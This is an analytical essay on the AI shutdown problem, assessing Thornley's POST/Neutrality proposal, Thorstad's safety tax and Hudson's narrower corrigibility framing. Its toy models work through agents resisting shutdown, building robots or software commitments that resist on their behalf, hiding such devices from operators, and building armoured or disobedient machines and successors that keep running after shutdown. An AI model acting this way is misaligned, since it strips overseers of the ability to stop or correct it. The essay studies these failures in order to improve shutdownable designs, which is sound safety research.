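Thornley accepts that recklessness is a disadvantage of his proposal and makes three replies. One is that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes make choices people dislike. This is true, but it leaves open how bad those choices will be. Another is that the reckless agent at least lets its operators shut it down afterwards. That limits the damage when the harm is gradual or reversible. But if the agent can do something irreversible in one timestep, the prospect of being shut down afterwards gives it no reason to hold back.

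His third reply is that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it. They could teach it to care about avoiding illegal actions, for example, so that the utility of stealing at the first timestep falls from 2 to 0. Working then gives more utility than stealing at either length (1 against 0 given length 1, and 101 against 100 given length 2), so the agent chooses to work. Thornley thinks operators could repeat this until they had removed all the bad effects of recklessness. If so, developers would need to get only POST right the first time, which partly answers the common worry that they must get an agent's goals right on the first critical try because a misaligned agent won't allow a second.

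Neutrality does make this plan easier to carry out. Covering up a theft takes effort, and a neutral agent won't make that effort just to avoid shutdown, so its operators have a good chance of noticing the theft. The agent might still hide it for another reason, such as to stop the bank from reversing the transfer. The operators should also shut the agent down before changing its goals. If it stays on during the change, it may achieve less, by its present standards, in a trajectory of the same length, and neutrality gives it no reason to accept that.

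Choosing the correction is harder. Subtracting 2 from the utility of any theft works when the agent can steal $2. If it could steal $4, the theft would still be worth 2 given length 1 and 102 given length 2, which is better than working. The penalty has to grow with the amount stolen and cover fraud and extortion as well as theft. An ordinary maximiser with the same crude goal would need no correction here, because stealing would probably lose it the $100. The prospect of losing later work can deter a badly designed agent from misbehaving while people are watching. It doesn't deter a neutral agent, whose other preferences therefore have to be better.

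Retraining therefore leads back towards the goal that Thornley hoped not to depend on, which is to create an agent that values what people value. It is still much better to approach that goal gradually, with an agent that doesn't fight its operators, than to have to reach it at the first attempt. But operators can correct only the faults they notice, and they usually notice them after the agent has done some harm. The reply is therefore convincing for thefts of $2, but much less convincing for harm that can't be undone.

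### Thorstad's safety tax

A safety tax is a loss of performance that developers accept in return for safety. Thorstad argues that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high one. He develops the argument using one group of designs, agents trained to satisfy POST, and draws on the experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026). The simplest agents in these experiments move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Training rewards them for varying their trajectory-length at random and for collecting as many coins as possible given that length.

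Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's "usefulness" by the share of coins it collects out of those it could have reached in a trajectory of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown gets 2 coins, while one that picks each length half the time averages 1.5, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. If the long trajectory offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since the second agent keeps randomising however many coins the long trajectory offers.

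This loss is limited as a proportion, because with two lengths and even chances the agent always averages at least half of what the better length offers. The proportional loss is larger in the theft example, where the neutral agent expects $3 and a maximiser expects $100. The neutral agent's share would be even smaller if stealing made early shutdown more likely still. Thornley's own example is therefore stronger evidence of a safety tax than the grid is.

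Thorstad doesn't test the argument on other designs, but part of it applies to them. A U-agent that treats early shutdown as a press would value working at 101 and stealing at 102, so it would also steal. Any agent that gives up nothing to avoid shutdown will lose opportunities that depend on it staying on, whether or not its preferences are complete. The argument doesn't cover cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, since an agent that had learned what people want could work to keep running when they wanted it to.

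One correct answer to Thorstad is that agents in the real world will choose between lotteries, so they won't randomise as they do in the grid. But the loss remains, because a neutral agent will never press the delay button if reaching it means collecting even a fraction of a coin less at each trajectory length, however many coins a longer trajectory would bring.

A better answer is that some of the loss comes from the shutdown problem itself. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues recognise that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximised this number in the grid would always delay its own shutdown, which they are trying to prevent. Thorstad replies in effect that longer trajectories are often better, because the agent can do more good in them. The operators can then usually leave the agent running. If its own conduct doesn't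 affect how long it runs, and its weights are reasonable, it loses nothing. In the investment example, a neutral+ agent with equal weights earns the same $2.97 on average as a maximiser.

The tax applies to work in which an agent has to act to avoid being shut down, for instance by keeping a client satisfied or staying within the law. Thorstad does not estimate how much work is like this, so his argument shows that the tax exists and can be large, but not that it is usually large. Developers could reduce it by training the agent to value the client's satisfaction for its own sake, given each trajectory-length. They would then have to identify everything that an ordinary maximiser would look after just to stay on, either in advance or by learning from the agent's mistakes.

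## Whether neutral agents manage the news

A neutral+ agent ignores how likely each trajectory-length is, but it judges an action by the utility it expects *given* each length. The U-agent similarly judged actions by the utility it expected given that the shutdown button was not pressed, so it would build an arm to press the button after bad news. In his paper on POST, Thornley admits that many proposed solutions give agents a reason to manage the news and that Neutrality+ is "no exception". He argues that this is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice.

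### A robot that resists after good news

Thornley's example is a variation on the 2015 coin toss. An agent that earns money for its user makes $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and at the first it also sees how a coin lands. After tails, it runs for a third timestep and earns nothing more. After heads, it would earn $3 at the third timestep, but there is a 0.8 chance that it shuts down before then. (Thornley's text switches the two sides of the coin partway through, but his numbers fit if heads is the good news.)

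Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. The robot reduces the chance of early shutdown after heads from 0.8 to 0.2.

| Outcome | Length | Total dollars | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, then early shutdown | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Heads, no early shutdown | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

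Given length 2, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. Given length 3, it expects:

- Without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5
- With the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33

The robot makes no difference given length 2 and is better given length 3, so even plain Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

The agent builds the robot to raise the chance of heads given a trajectory of length 3, not to run longer. Without the robot, early shutdown happens only after heads, so a long trajectory is evidence of tails, and the chance of heads given length 3 is 1 in 6. With the robot, that chance is 4 in 9. If early shutdown had been equally likely after heads and tails, a robot that reduced it equally after both would have been worth nothing to the agent.

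Thornley points out that the agent can manage the news without treating its own choices as evidence. It can do so even if it follows causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would bring about, because managing the news only requires conditioning on the trajectory-length. An agent that instead imagined the length being set from outside would expect $3.50 given length 3 either way, so it would have no use for the robot.

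### How much the agent will pay

Thornley replies, in part, that commitments like this take resources that the agent could have used for its goal. If the robot costs $1 at the first timestep, building it lowers the amount the agent expects from $2 to $1 given length 2, and from $2.50 to $2.33 given length 3, so the agent declines to build it.

Thornley doesn't calculate the highest cost the agent would accept, but it follows from his numbers. A free robot raises the agent's expected payoff by $0.83 given length 3 and by nothing given length 2. A cost of *c* lowers it by *c* at both lengths. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, the robot's net value is 0.83 − 2*c*, which is positive when *c* is below about $0.42.

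| Cost of the robot | Neutrality alone | Neutrality+ with equal scales |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Build | Build |
| Between $0 and $0.42 | Either | Build |
| Between $0.42 and $0.83 | Either | Don't build |
| More than $0.83 | Don't build | Don't build |

The break-even cost also depends on the prize. If the agent could earn *R* dollars instead of $3 at the third timestep after heads, the robot would add (4/9 − 1/6) × *R*, or about 0.28*R*, to what the agent expects given length 3. The break-even cost is half of that, about 0.14*R*. The agent would pay up to $13.89 for a prize of $100 and up to about $139,000 for a prize of $1 million. A cost of $1 no longer deters it once the prize exceeds $7.20.

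This is a serious difference from ordinary resistance to shutdown, where a neutral agent won't give up even a hundredth of a paperclip to run longer, however much it could make in the extra time. A small fixed loss therefore deters resistance at any stakes. But an agent that manages the news weighs the loss against a gain that grows with the stakes. Thornley is right that a large enough loss will deter a neutral+ agent, but how large depends on what the agent hopes to gain. A fee for computing time or a mild trained dislike of such commitments would protect the operators only when little was at stake.

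The break-even cost of the robot also depends on the weights. It rises from about 42 cents to about 82 cents with the weights that suited the investment example, 0.01 for the shorter length and 0.99 for the longer one.

### Where the bad news goes

In one respect, a neutral+ agent is safer than a U-agent. Suppose a coin toss immediately adds $10 to the user's account on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent can arrange to shut down early after tails and keep running after heads. As in the coin-and-arm example, a U-agent would value this arrangement at 10 and leaving things alone at 5.

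A neutral+ agent also counts the cases in which it shuts down early. If it leaves things alone, it expects $5 given each length, for a total of $10. If it makes the arrangement, it expects $0 given the shorter length and $10 given the longer one, which also totals $10. The arrangement only moves the bad news from the longer length to the shorter one, so an agent that weights the lengths equally gains nothing, and any cost would deter it.

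This protection is easy to lose. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, leaving things alone is worth 5 and the arrangement is worth 9.9, so the agent behaves much like a U-agent. Equal weights don't help if the good news is rare. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1,000. If it leaves things alone, its total is 0.002. If it could be sure of shutting down early after every loss and continuing to run after a win, its total would be 1,000. Equal weights also don't help in the robot example, where the prize arrives only at the third timestep and an agent that shuts down early never reaches it.

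### Binding itself in advance

Thornley also replies that the agent can manage the news only if it can commit itself before the news arrives. Suppose it has no robot, the coin has landed heads and one timestep has passed. If the agent leaves the button alone, it earns $1 now and has a 0.2 chance of earning $3 at the next timestep. If it resists shutdown, it loses the $1 but raises that chance to 0.8. Leaving the button alone therefore earns it $1 rather than $0 given the shorter length, and $4 rather than $3 given the longer one. So the agent leaves the button alone, even though it would have built the robot before the toss.

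This reply is correct, and the same was true of the U-agent, but it is less reassuring the more easily a capable agent can commit itself. Building a physical robot is a large undertaking, but an agent that writes software could do the same job with a routine program that waits for a price to change and then carries out an instruction. The agent could also give the job to another AI. In a forum discussion, Thornley conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents, if doing so looks good enough given each trajectory-length.

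The agent may not need a device. Thornley's argument that agents can keep their incomplete preferences without being exploited relies on their ability to make a plan and stick to it. An agent with that ability could decide before the toss to resist shutdown after heads, and then do so. This would also be cheaper than a robot, because the agent would pay only when the coin landed heads. On Thornley's numbers, with equal scales, it would adopt the plan if resisting cost less than about $0.58, compared with $0.42 for a robot paid for in advance. Its developers would need to train it to stick to plans that protect it from exploitation but not to plans for resisting shutdown.

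### Whether the operators would notice

When a neutral agent does commit itself, it chooses the cheapest way, which Thornley expects to be easy to see. In his example, an agent can build a robot secretly for $1, with a 0.01 chance that the operators shut the agent down immediately, or openly for $0.50, with a 0.99 chance that they do. The agent ignores the difference between those probabilities. Building openly leaves it 50 cents better off at every later shutdown time and no worse off if it is shut down immediately, so it builds openly, even though this makes immediate shutdown almost certain.

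The recklessness that leads a neutral agent to steal is useful to the operators here. In this example, a neutral+ agent with equal scales would build neither robot if it had that option, because even 50 cents is more than the break-even cost. It would build the open robot if the prize were more than $3.60.

But the agent may have a reason for secrecy other than avoiding shutdown. If the operators see the robot, they might dismantle it and leave the agent running. The table shows the options for a prize of $10.

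| Option | Dollars given length 2 | Dollars given length 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 3.67 | 5.67 |
| Secret robot for $1 | 1 | 5.44 | 6.44 |
| Open robot for $0.50, which the operators leave alone | 1.50 | 5.94 | 7.44 |
| Open robot for $0.50, which the operators dismantle | 1.50 | 3.17 | 4.67 |

If the agent expects the operators to dismantle an open robot, it will build the secret one.

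Operators who found such a robot would probably shut the agent down as well, but the agent gives no weight to how probable that is. It considers what will happen to the robot given that they leave the agent running. Suppose the operators shut the agent down immediately in 99 cases out of 100, and dismantle only the robot in half of the remaining cases. The open robot is then worth 6.33 in total, and the agent prefers the secret one, which is worth 6.44. For the agent to prefer the open robot, dismantling only the robot must be unlikely compared with leaving both the robot and the agent alone, not just unlikely overall.

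That may often be true. If the operators have seen the robot and the agent is still running, perhaps they don't mind or weren't paying attention, and in either case the robot is safe. An agent that expects this has no reason to hide anything. Software is a harder case, because the easiest commitment to make may be a few lines in a long program that nobody reads closely. The operators then don't notice it, even though the agent doesn't try to hide it.

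### Shutting down after all but the best news

Thornley has a further reply for cases where it is hard to tell which commitment would require the agent to give up the least. He expects the agent to commit mainly to shutting itself down immediately unless it gets the very best news. If it does, its long trajectories will nearly always follow good news, and it will gain little by also committing to resist shutdown.

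His coin-toss example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent can install a device that causes an early shutdown 99 per cent of the time when the coin lands tails.

| Arrangement | Chance of early shutdown after tails | Chance of early shutdown after heads | Chance of heads given length 3 | Dollars expected given length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 2.50 |
| Robot only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 3.33 |
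| Device only | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4.86 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 4.96 |

The device is worth much more to the agent than the robot is. Once the agent has the device, the robot adds only about 11 cents given length 3, instead of 83. With equal scales, the most the agent would pay for the robot falls from 0.14 times the prize to about 0.018 times the prize. A cost of $1 would now deter it from building the robot for any prize up to about $57. The incentive to build the robot is nearly eight times weaker, but it still grows with the prize, and only a device that never failed would remove it.

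Thornley calls this kind of commitment fairly benign, and adds that the agent would resist shutdown only as often as it received the best possible news. For an operator worried about losing control, an agent that keeps shutting itself down is better than one that resists shutdown. But such an agent isn't much use, and it violates the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. It may also take bad gambles with its user's money if it can arrange to shut down after losing.

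The rare cases of resistance might also be the worst ones. If an agent cares only about paperclips, the best news for it might be that it has found a way to take over a country's steel supply. Its operators would then be especially anxious to stop it, which is also when an agent built to protect good news would resist them. The 2015 paper made a similar point about operators who want to press the button when a faulty utility function is scoring highest. So a low probability of resistance is less reassuring than it would be if resistance came at random.

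### Surviving as evidence of power

Conditioning on trajectory-length can also give an agent evidence about itself. In a case Thornley calls Evidence of Power, the agent cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown as before. This time, it would take its survival after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, so it would expect to make 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2.

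| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips given length 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips given length 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Probability of length 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Allowing shutdown is better given length 1, and resisting is better given length 2, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice and ReSIC is false. Thornley, who credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting cases of this kind, concludes that neutral agents may resist. If a paperclip counts the same at both lengths, Neutrality+ does settle the choice, but the result is worse. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

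The agent resists directly at the moment of choice, without needing a robot or a plan made in advance, so Thornley's point about binding doesn't apply. He has four other answers.

One is that surviving after *allowing* shutdown is good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this to outweigh the evidence of power, since agents will probably be less certain about human cooperation than about their own abilities. In the example, the agent would prefer to allow shutdown only if it then expected more than 8 paperclips at the second timestep, instead of 2. That is possible if people's goodwill makes an enormous difference to what the agent can achieve. It is less plausible if people would oppose the agent's goals once they understood them, because its survival may only mean that they don't understand those goals yet.

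Thornley next answers that surviving after a *feeble* attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. He adds an option to resist using few resources, which gives the agent a 0.1001 chance of reaching the second timestep, where it would expect 11 paperclips. A neutral agent prefers this option to the stronger attempt, so it resists in a way that hardly ever works.

His numbers are hard to reconcile with his reasoning. An agent that allows shutdown already has a 0.1 chance of surviving. If the feeble attempt raises that chance to 0.1001 and never makes shutdown more likely, then at least 999 out of 1,000 agents that survive after making the attempt would have survived anyway. Survival is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is powerful. An attempt is most informative when it usually works for a powerful agent and usually fails for a weak one.

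Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be powerful or weak. It would make 12 paperclips at the second timestep if it is powerful and 2 if it is weak. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip at the first timestep, and any attempt to resist uses up that paperclip.

| Option | Chance of survival if powerful | Chance of survival if weak | Chance that it is powerful, given survival | Total over both lengths |
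|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Feeble attempt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Moderate attempt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 + 11 = 11 |
| Overwhelming attempt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |

A neutral+ agent with equal scales makes the moderate attempt, which raises its chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.5. So its preference for informative attempts rules out the overwhelming attempt, as Thornley hoped, but doesn't ensure that the attempt it makes will fail.

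His third answer is stronger. As the agent learns more about its own power and people's intentions, it has less to learn from surviving, while resisting still uses up resources. In the last example, an agent that is 99 per cent sure it is powerful allows shutdown, which scores 13.9 against about 12 for the moderate attempt. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is weak also allows shutdown. Resisting is better only if the agent's confidence that it is powerful is between about 3 and 77 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest when an agent is new, newly upgraded or working somewhere unfamiliar, and developers could reduce it by giving the agent accurate information about what it can do.

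Thornley again suggests training agents to be averse to resisting. A weak aversion is enough in ordinary cases. But in Evidence of Power, the aversion would have to be worth at least 7 paperclips to make ReSIC true, or more than 3 at each length to change the choice of a neutral+ agent with equal scales. If the agent expected 1,000 paperclips after surviving instead of 10, these thresholds would rise to 997 and 498.

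## Whether neutral agents build successors that obey shutdown

The robot in the coin-toss example is built to resist shutdown. Most of what an agent builds will have some other job, such as moving earth or sending invoices, and people will still want to be able to stop it. In a footnote to his paper on POST, Thornley claims an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents. He argues that those agents behave as if they were certain that no shutdown will come, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, although Holtman added a penalty to his design to give his agent one. A neutral+ agent gives some weight to shutting down early, so Thornley's explanation doesn't apply to it, but it may lack the incentive for another reason.

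### Keeping the receiver in working order

Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips per timestep, and the receiver that picks up its shutdown signal is wearing out. Repairing the receiver would use enough wire to make one paperclip. The agent would then make 99 paperclips if it runs for one timestep and 199 if it runs for two, instead of 100 and 200. The repair makes early shutdown more likely, but the agent gives no weight to that. As long as both lengths remain possible, Neutrality requires the agent to leave the receiver alone, because it rules out giving up paperclips to change the probability of early shutdown in either direction.

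Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving the signal. If two agents both get the signal after one timestep, and one stops while the other keeps working, both trajectories have length 1, so POST allows an agent to prefer one to the other. An agent that counts the paperclips it makes after the signal will prefer to keep working. Thornley's examples end at the signal, on the assumption that the agent then stops. Developers would have to make it stop by some other means.

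An agent might repair a broken receiver if its operators would otherwise stop it in a way that didn't count as a signal, such as with a hammer. Given that no signal arrives, it would expect fewer paperclips with a broken receiver than with a working one. But it would then also have a reason to protect itself against hammers, like the robot that guards its battery. In any case, a U-agent has the same reason to keep its button working.

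### The heavy machinery again

Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper implies that a U-agent writes software that ignores the shutdown button if obedient software would reduce its normal utility even slightly. Thornley doesn't work through a case like this for his own agents, but his conditions determine what they would do. Suppose a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips is building machines to make them. If it connected the machines to the operators' button, it would make one fewer paperclip, whatever its trajectory-length.

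| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips given length 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Paperclips given length 2 | 200 | 201 |

Building the disobedient machines gives the agent a better result at both lengths, so Neutrality requires it to build them. When the operators press the button, the agent shuts down and the machines keep going. The agent cares only about paperclips, so the harm the machines do doesn't affect its choice. Developers can't change that choice by giving the lengths different weights. Inspectors also can't change it by threatening to shut the agent down if they find machines with no connection to the button, because the agent ignores how likely early shutdown is.

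The agent may have its own reasons to want a stop function. If machines without one would run out of control and lose the agent 3 paperclips at the second timestep, they would yield 101 and 198. With equal scales, that totals 299, which is less than the obedient machines' 300. But this is a reason to install a switch that the agent can operate, and such a switch may be useless after the agent has shut down.

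Thornley's claimed advantage appears once the agent cares about what its machines do after it shuts down. Suppose developers train it to count machines that keep running after its shutdown as a loss of 20 paperclips. If both trajectories end in shutdown, the disobedient machines are worth 81 and 181, a total of 262, so the agent builds the obedient ones. A U-agent with the same loss in its shutdown utility would receive full compensation for it, so it would still build the disobedient machines. To change the U-agent's choice, developers would have to make its normal goal penalise disobedient machines even when nobody presses the button.

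A neutral+ agent can take account of harm that arises only after shutdown, but its developers have to make it care enough about that harm. If the longer trajectory never ends in shutdown and has a weight of 0.99, the loss arises only in the shorter one, which has a weight of 0.01. The loss would then have to exceed 100 paperclips to outweigh the one paperclip that the agent saves. The fixed-weight agents discussed earlier have the same difficulty.

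### Machines that outlast the agent

In the case above, the agent neglects the button in order to save a paperclip. It has a much stronger motive to neglect the button if it also values what its machines produce after it shuts down. The goal of Thornley's money-making agent, for example, doesn't require the money to reach its user's account before the agent shuts down. A trading program the agent left running could keep adding to the account for years.

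Suppose the agent can now connect the paperclip machines to the button without giving up any paperclips. Machines that ignore the button can make another 1,000 paperclips after the agent shuts down, but there is a 50% chance that the operators will dismantle them first. The agent can give up 50 paperclips to add armour that prevents the operators from dismantling them.

| | Obedient machines | Disobedient machines | Disobedient machines with armour |
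|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips given length 1 | 100 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Paperclips given length 2 | 200 | 700 | 1,150 |

Neutrality requires the agent to build the armoured machines, and so to use resources making its machines harder to stop. A neutral agent would never do that merely to keep itself running. POST permits it here because the agent can still prefer one trajectory to another of the same length. The agent has no reason to run for longer, but it still wants more paperclips, and it can get them from machines that keep running after it shuts down.

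If building unstoppable machines counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false here, because every way of allowing shutdown is worse for the agent at both lengths. Thornley usually expects ReSIC to hold because resisting diverts resources from the agent's goal, but here the armour serves that goal. If building such machines doesn't count as resisting, ReSIC may still hold, but then Thornley's proof covers only the agent's own shutdown.

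Developers could try to train the agent to count only what happens before its shutdown signal. That would remove the motive for armour, but the agent would again leave out the connection to the button whenever doing so saved a paperclip. It might also take out loans for its user that came due after it shut down.

Designers could instead redefine a trajectory's length to end only when the last of the agent's machines stopped. POST would then cover the machines' running time as well, and the agent would have no reason to extend it. But connecting the machines to the shutdown button would still lose the agent a paperclip at every length, so it would build them without that connection. Someone would also have to define which machines were the agent's, which is hard if it has sold some or given instructions to another company's software.

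### What copies inherit

Thornley cites the 2015 paper and a 2024 post by Rubi Hudson as earlier sources for the worry that new agents might resist shutdown. Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out, but offers three replies.

The first is about copying. An agent might build other agents to share its work, and the easiest way to build them is to copy its own parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. A perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make an equally capable copy that wasn't neutral, the agent would have to find out which parameters to change, and how.

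This is a good reply for an agent that needs more agents like itself, but it doesn't apply to the machinery. The software that controls a digger isn't a copy of the agent and has no preferences about shutdown, so there is no neutrality to remove. The agent only has to leave out the shutdown function, which is less work than including it.

Copies also raise a separate problem, because each is neutral about *its own* shutdown. Suppose that two copies have separate buttons, and the operators are about to press the first one's. The second can give up one paperclip to jam that button, letting the first make 10 more. By jamming it, the second copy expects a net gain of nine paperclips, whatever the length of its own trajectory, so Neutrality requires it to do so. The first copy would do the same for the second. A single signal that stopped every copy at once would remove this motive, since all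 the copies would then have trajectories of the same length.

If a neutral agent and its helpers have separate shutdown buttons, the agent may not even want the helpers to be neutral. In the example of working or stealing, a neutral agent steals and earns an expected $3, while an ordinary maximiser works and earns $100. Suppose a neutral agent delegates this job to a helper that will finish before the agent itself could shut down. At each of its own trajectory-lengths, the agent gets an expected $3 from a copy of itself and $100 from a maximiser. It would pay up to $97 more for the maximiser because the maximiser tries to avoid being shut down. A shared shutdown signal would also remove this motive, but the agent would then prefer helpers that steal.

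### Training other models and prompting them

Thornley's second reply is that an agent building a non-neutral agent faces its own alignment problem. It would probably have to train the new agent, which might not do what its builder wanted. Thornley cites the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that AI systems won't want to improve themselves for similar reasons.

This gives an agent a reason to be cautious about creating a powerful successor with goals of its own. But a paperclip agent's concern would be whether the successor makes paperclips. It could try to control the successor itself without connecting it to the operators' button.

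The claim that non-neutral copies are hard to make is also in tension with Thornley's hope that neutrality is easy to train. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Its score for choosing at random between trajectory-lengths rose from 0.009 to 0.998 out of 1, and it kept a perfect score for choosing the better result at each length. The experiment didn't test whether training can remove neutrality, and a small model answering multiple-choice questions is very different from a capable agent. Still, if brief training can add neutrality without making the model less useful, similar training might be able to remove it.

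Agents in 2026 can often get help without training anything, by writing instructions for a model that somebody else has already trained. If the helper is another instance of the same model, its parameters are identical and Thornley's argument about copies applies, although instructions can change how a model behaves. If an agent tells its helper to finish the job before responding to any request to stop, that one sentence has in effect made the helper an imperfect copy. Another company's model may never have been trained to be neutral. Suppose copies of the agent would make 100 and 200 paperclips at the two lengths, while the other company's model would make 101 and 201. The agent must then choose the other model, for the same reason that it built the disobedient machines.

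AI research is a harder case for Thornley's reply. The Next Web's June 2026 news report *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a developer whose own model now does much of its programming. An agent that helps produce its developer's next model doesn't need to set up its own training process, because the developer already has one, and aligning the result is the developer's problem. A neutral agent assigned to this work would have no reason to take extra trouble over whether the next model was neutral, unless its developers had made it value that.

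### Watching what agents build

Thornley's third reply is that people can watch for agents that build non-neutral agents and train them not to do so. He thinks this is much easier than watching for every possible kind of resistance to shutdown. He adds that a neutral agent will probably do such building openly, a point he also makes about managing the news.

That is plausible for a large training run, which takes a great deal of computing power, but less so for short programs and written instructions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was producing 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on the code-sharing site GitHub. Inside Anthropic, human review had become the bottleneck. Even a reviewer with enough time may overlook a missing stop function more easily than a harmful instruction, because the reviewer can see the instruction but has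 to think of the missing function.

Operators might do better to make obedience the easy option, by letting agents start programs and helpers only through a system that automatically connects each one to the shutdown button. An agent would then have to do extra work to avoid the connection. If that work reduced its output by one paperclip at each length, the first table would be reversed, with 101 and 201 for obedient machines and 100 and 200 for disobedient ones. Neutrality would then require the agent to build the obedient machines, however small the difference. This wouldn't be enough if the agent values output after its own shutdown, because it would accept losing one paperclip to gain 950.

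Training an aversion to building disobedient machines has similar limits. An aversion worth just over one paperclip at each length would be enough in the first case, but the armoured machines would require one worth about 950. The aversion would also need to cover many kinds of machine, because a neutral agent gains a paperclip by leaving out a stop function. If the aversion covers robots but not scheduled programs, the agent has a reason to use scheduled programs. By contrast, a patchy aversion to *resisting* shutdown may be enough, because a neutral agent has no reason to look for the gaps.

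### Hudson's case for a narrower problem

These difficulties count against Thornley's proposal only if a solution to the shutdown problem has to cover successors. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson (2024) argues for treating successors separately. Hudson starts from Max Harms's view that corrigibility should be the only objective people try to give a potentially superintelligent AI. Harms lists the properties that such an objective would include, which leaves open whether the list is complete and how an agent should trade the properties off against each other. Hudson prefers to reduce corrigibility to a bare minimum and try to solve that.

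The post's subtitle describes the corrigibility of subagents as "not anti-natural". Harms, who posts as Raelifin, uses the term for goals that require learning to think in ways that go against the mental habits of general competence, such as keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks. Any process that selects for intelligence will tend to select for these habits.

Accepting one's own shutdown looks anti-natural in this sense, because an agent that tracks what its plans depend on will notice that nearly all of them depend on its still running. Building a machine with an off-switch is different. The switch is a feature of the agent's product, like handrails on a bridge, and developers can include it in the agent's goal along with everything else they want from its work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps to a narrow definition, in which a goal is corrigible if it gives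 an AI no incentive to avoid proper changes to its goal or shutdown.

This division of the problem works well in the first machinery case. Developers could make the agent count each set of disobedient machines as a loss of 2 paperclips, which would reduce their value to 99 and 199. If the developers set the loss too low, or forgot about some kind of machine, they could shut the agent down and change its goal. They could do so only because the agent accepted shutdown, so it makes sense to get the agent to accept shutdown first.

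But a shutdown button is meant for cases where the agent's goal has turned out wrong. If building obedient successors is part of that goal, that part may be wrong too. Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike tampering with the button apply equally to training them to dislike building machines that ignore it.

Retraining the agent also does not change machines it has already built. If it has passed its work to an equally capable successor, the operators face the original shutdown problem again, this time with an agent that may not be neutral. The successor might cause all the harm, even if the first agent shuts down as soon as anyone asks.

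Thorstad similarly narrows the problem. He lists the 2015 paper's requirement that an agent preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down "as the system evolves", but sets it aside as beyond the scope of his discussion. This is reasonable for asking whether a particular agent would resist a request to stop. But Thorstad is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and such an agent could shut down on request, as he requires, after starting other machines that would cause the catastrophe without it.

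## Whether an agent would keep its incomplete preferences

The 2015 requirement on successors also covers an agent that changes itself. A neutral agent allows shutdown because of the gaps in its preferences. If those gaps led it into bad trades, it might have a reason to close them, and it could then lose its neutrality.

### Trading down

Suppose an agent satisfies POST and cares only about paperclips, and a trader can offer it whole trajectories. The agent starts with a long trajectory containing 101 paperclips. The trader offers a short one containing 50 in exchange. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers a long trajectory containing 100 paperclips for the short one, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up worse off by its own standards, because among long trajectories it prefers 101 paperclips to 100.

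If the agent accepts each offer half the time, it ends up with the 100 paperclips a quarter of the time. But a trader can repeat each offer until the agent accepts. The trader can then offer to return the missing paperclip in exchange for half a paperclip. The agent will accept because it prefers 100.5 paperclips to 100, and the trader can begin again. Decision theorists call this scheme a money pump.

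The agent's preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never reaches one through choices they merely permit. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is exploitable. The paperclip agent is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

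The agent could protect itself by completing its preferences. If it valued a paperclip the same at every trajectory length, it would prefer 101 paperclips to 50 and refuse the first swap. But it would then be an ordinary maximiser, which resists shutdown.

### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves an agent must act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have chosen. People often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of this claim. The best known of these, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It doesn't show that an agent that violates an axiom will make bad trades.

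Thornley's alternative is that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After the first swap, the paperclip agent has turned down a long trajectory with 101 paperclips, so it refuses the long trajectory with 100. If it had started with the short trajectory, it could have accepted the long trajectory with 100. The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, because the agent has no preference between the short trajectory and the long one with 100 paperclips.

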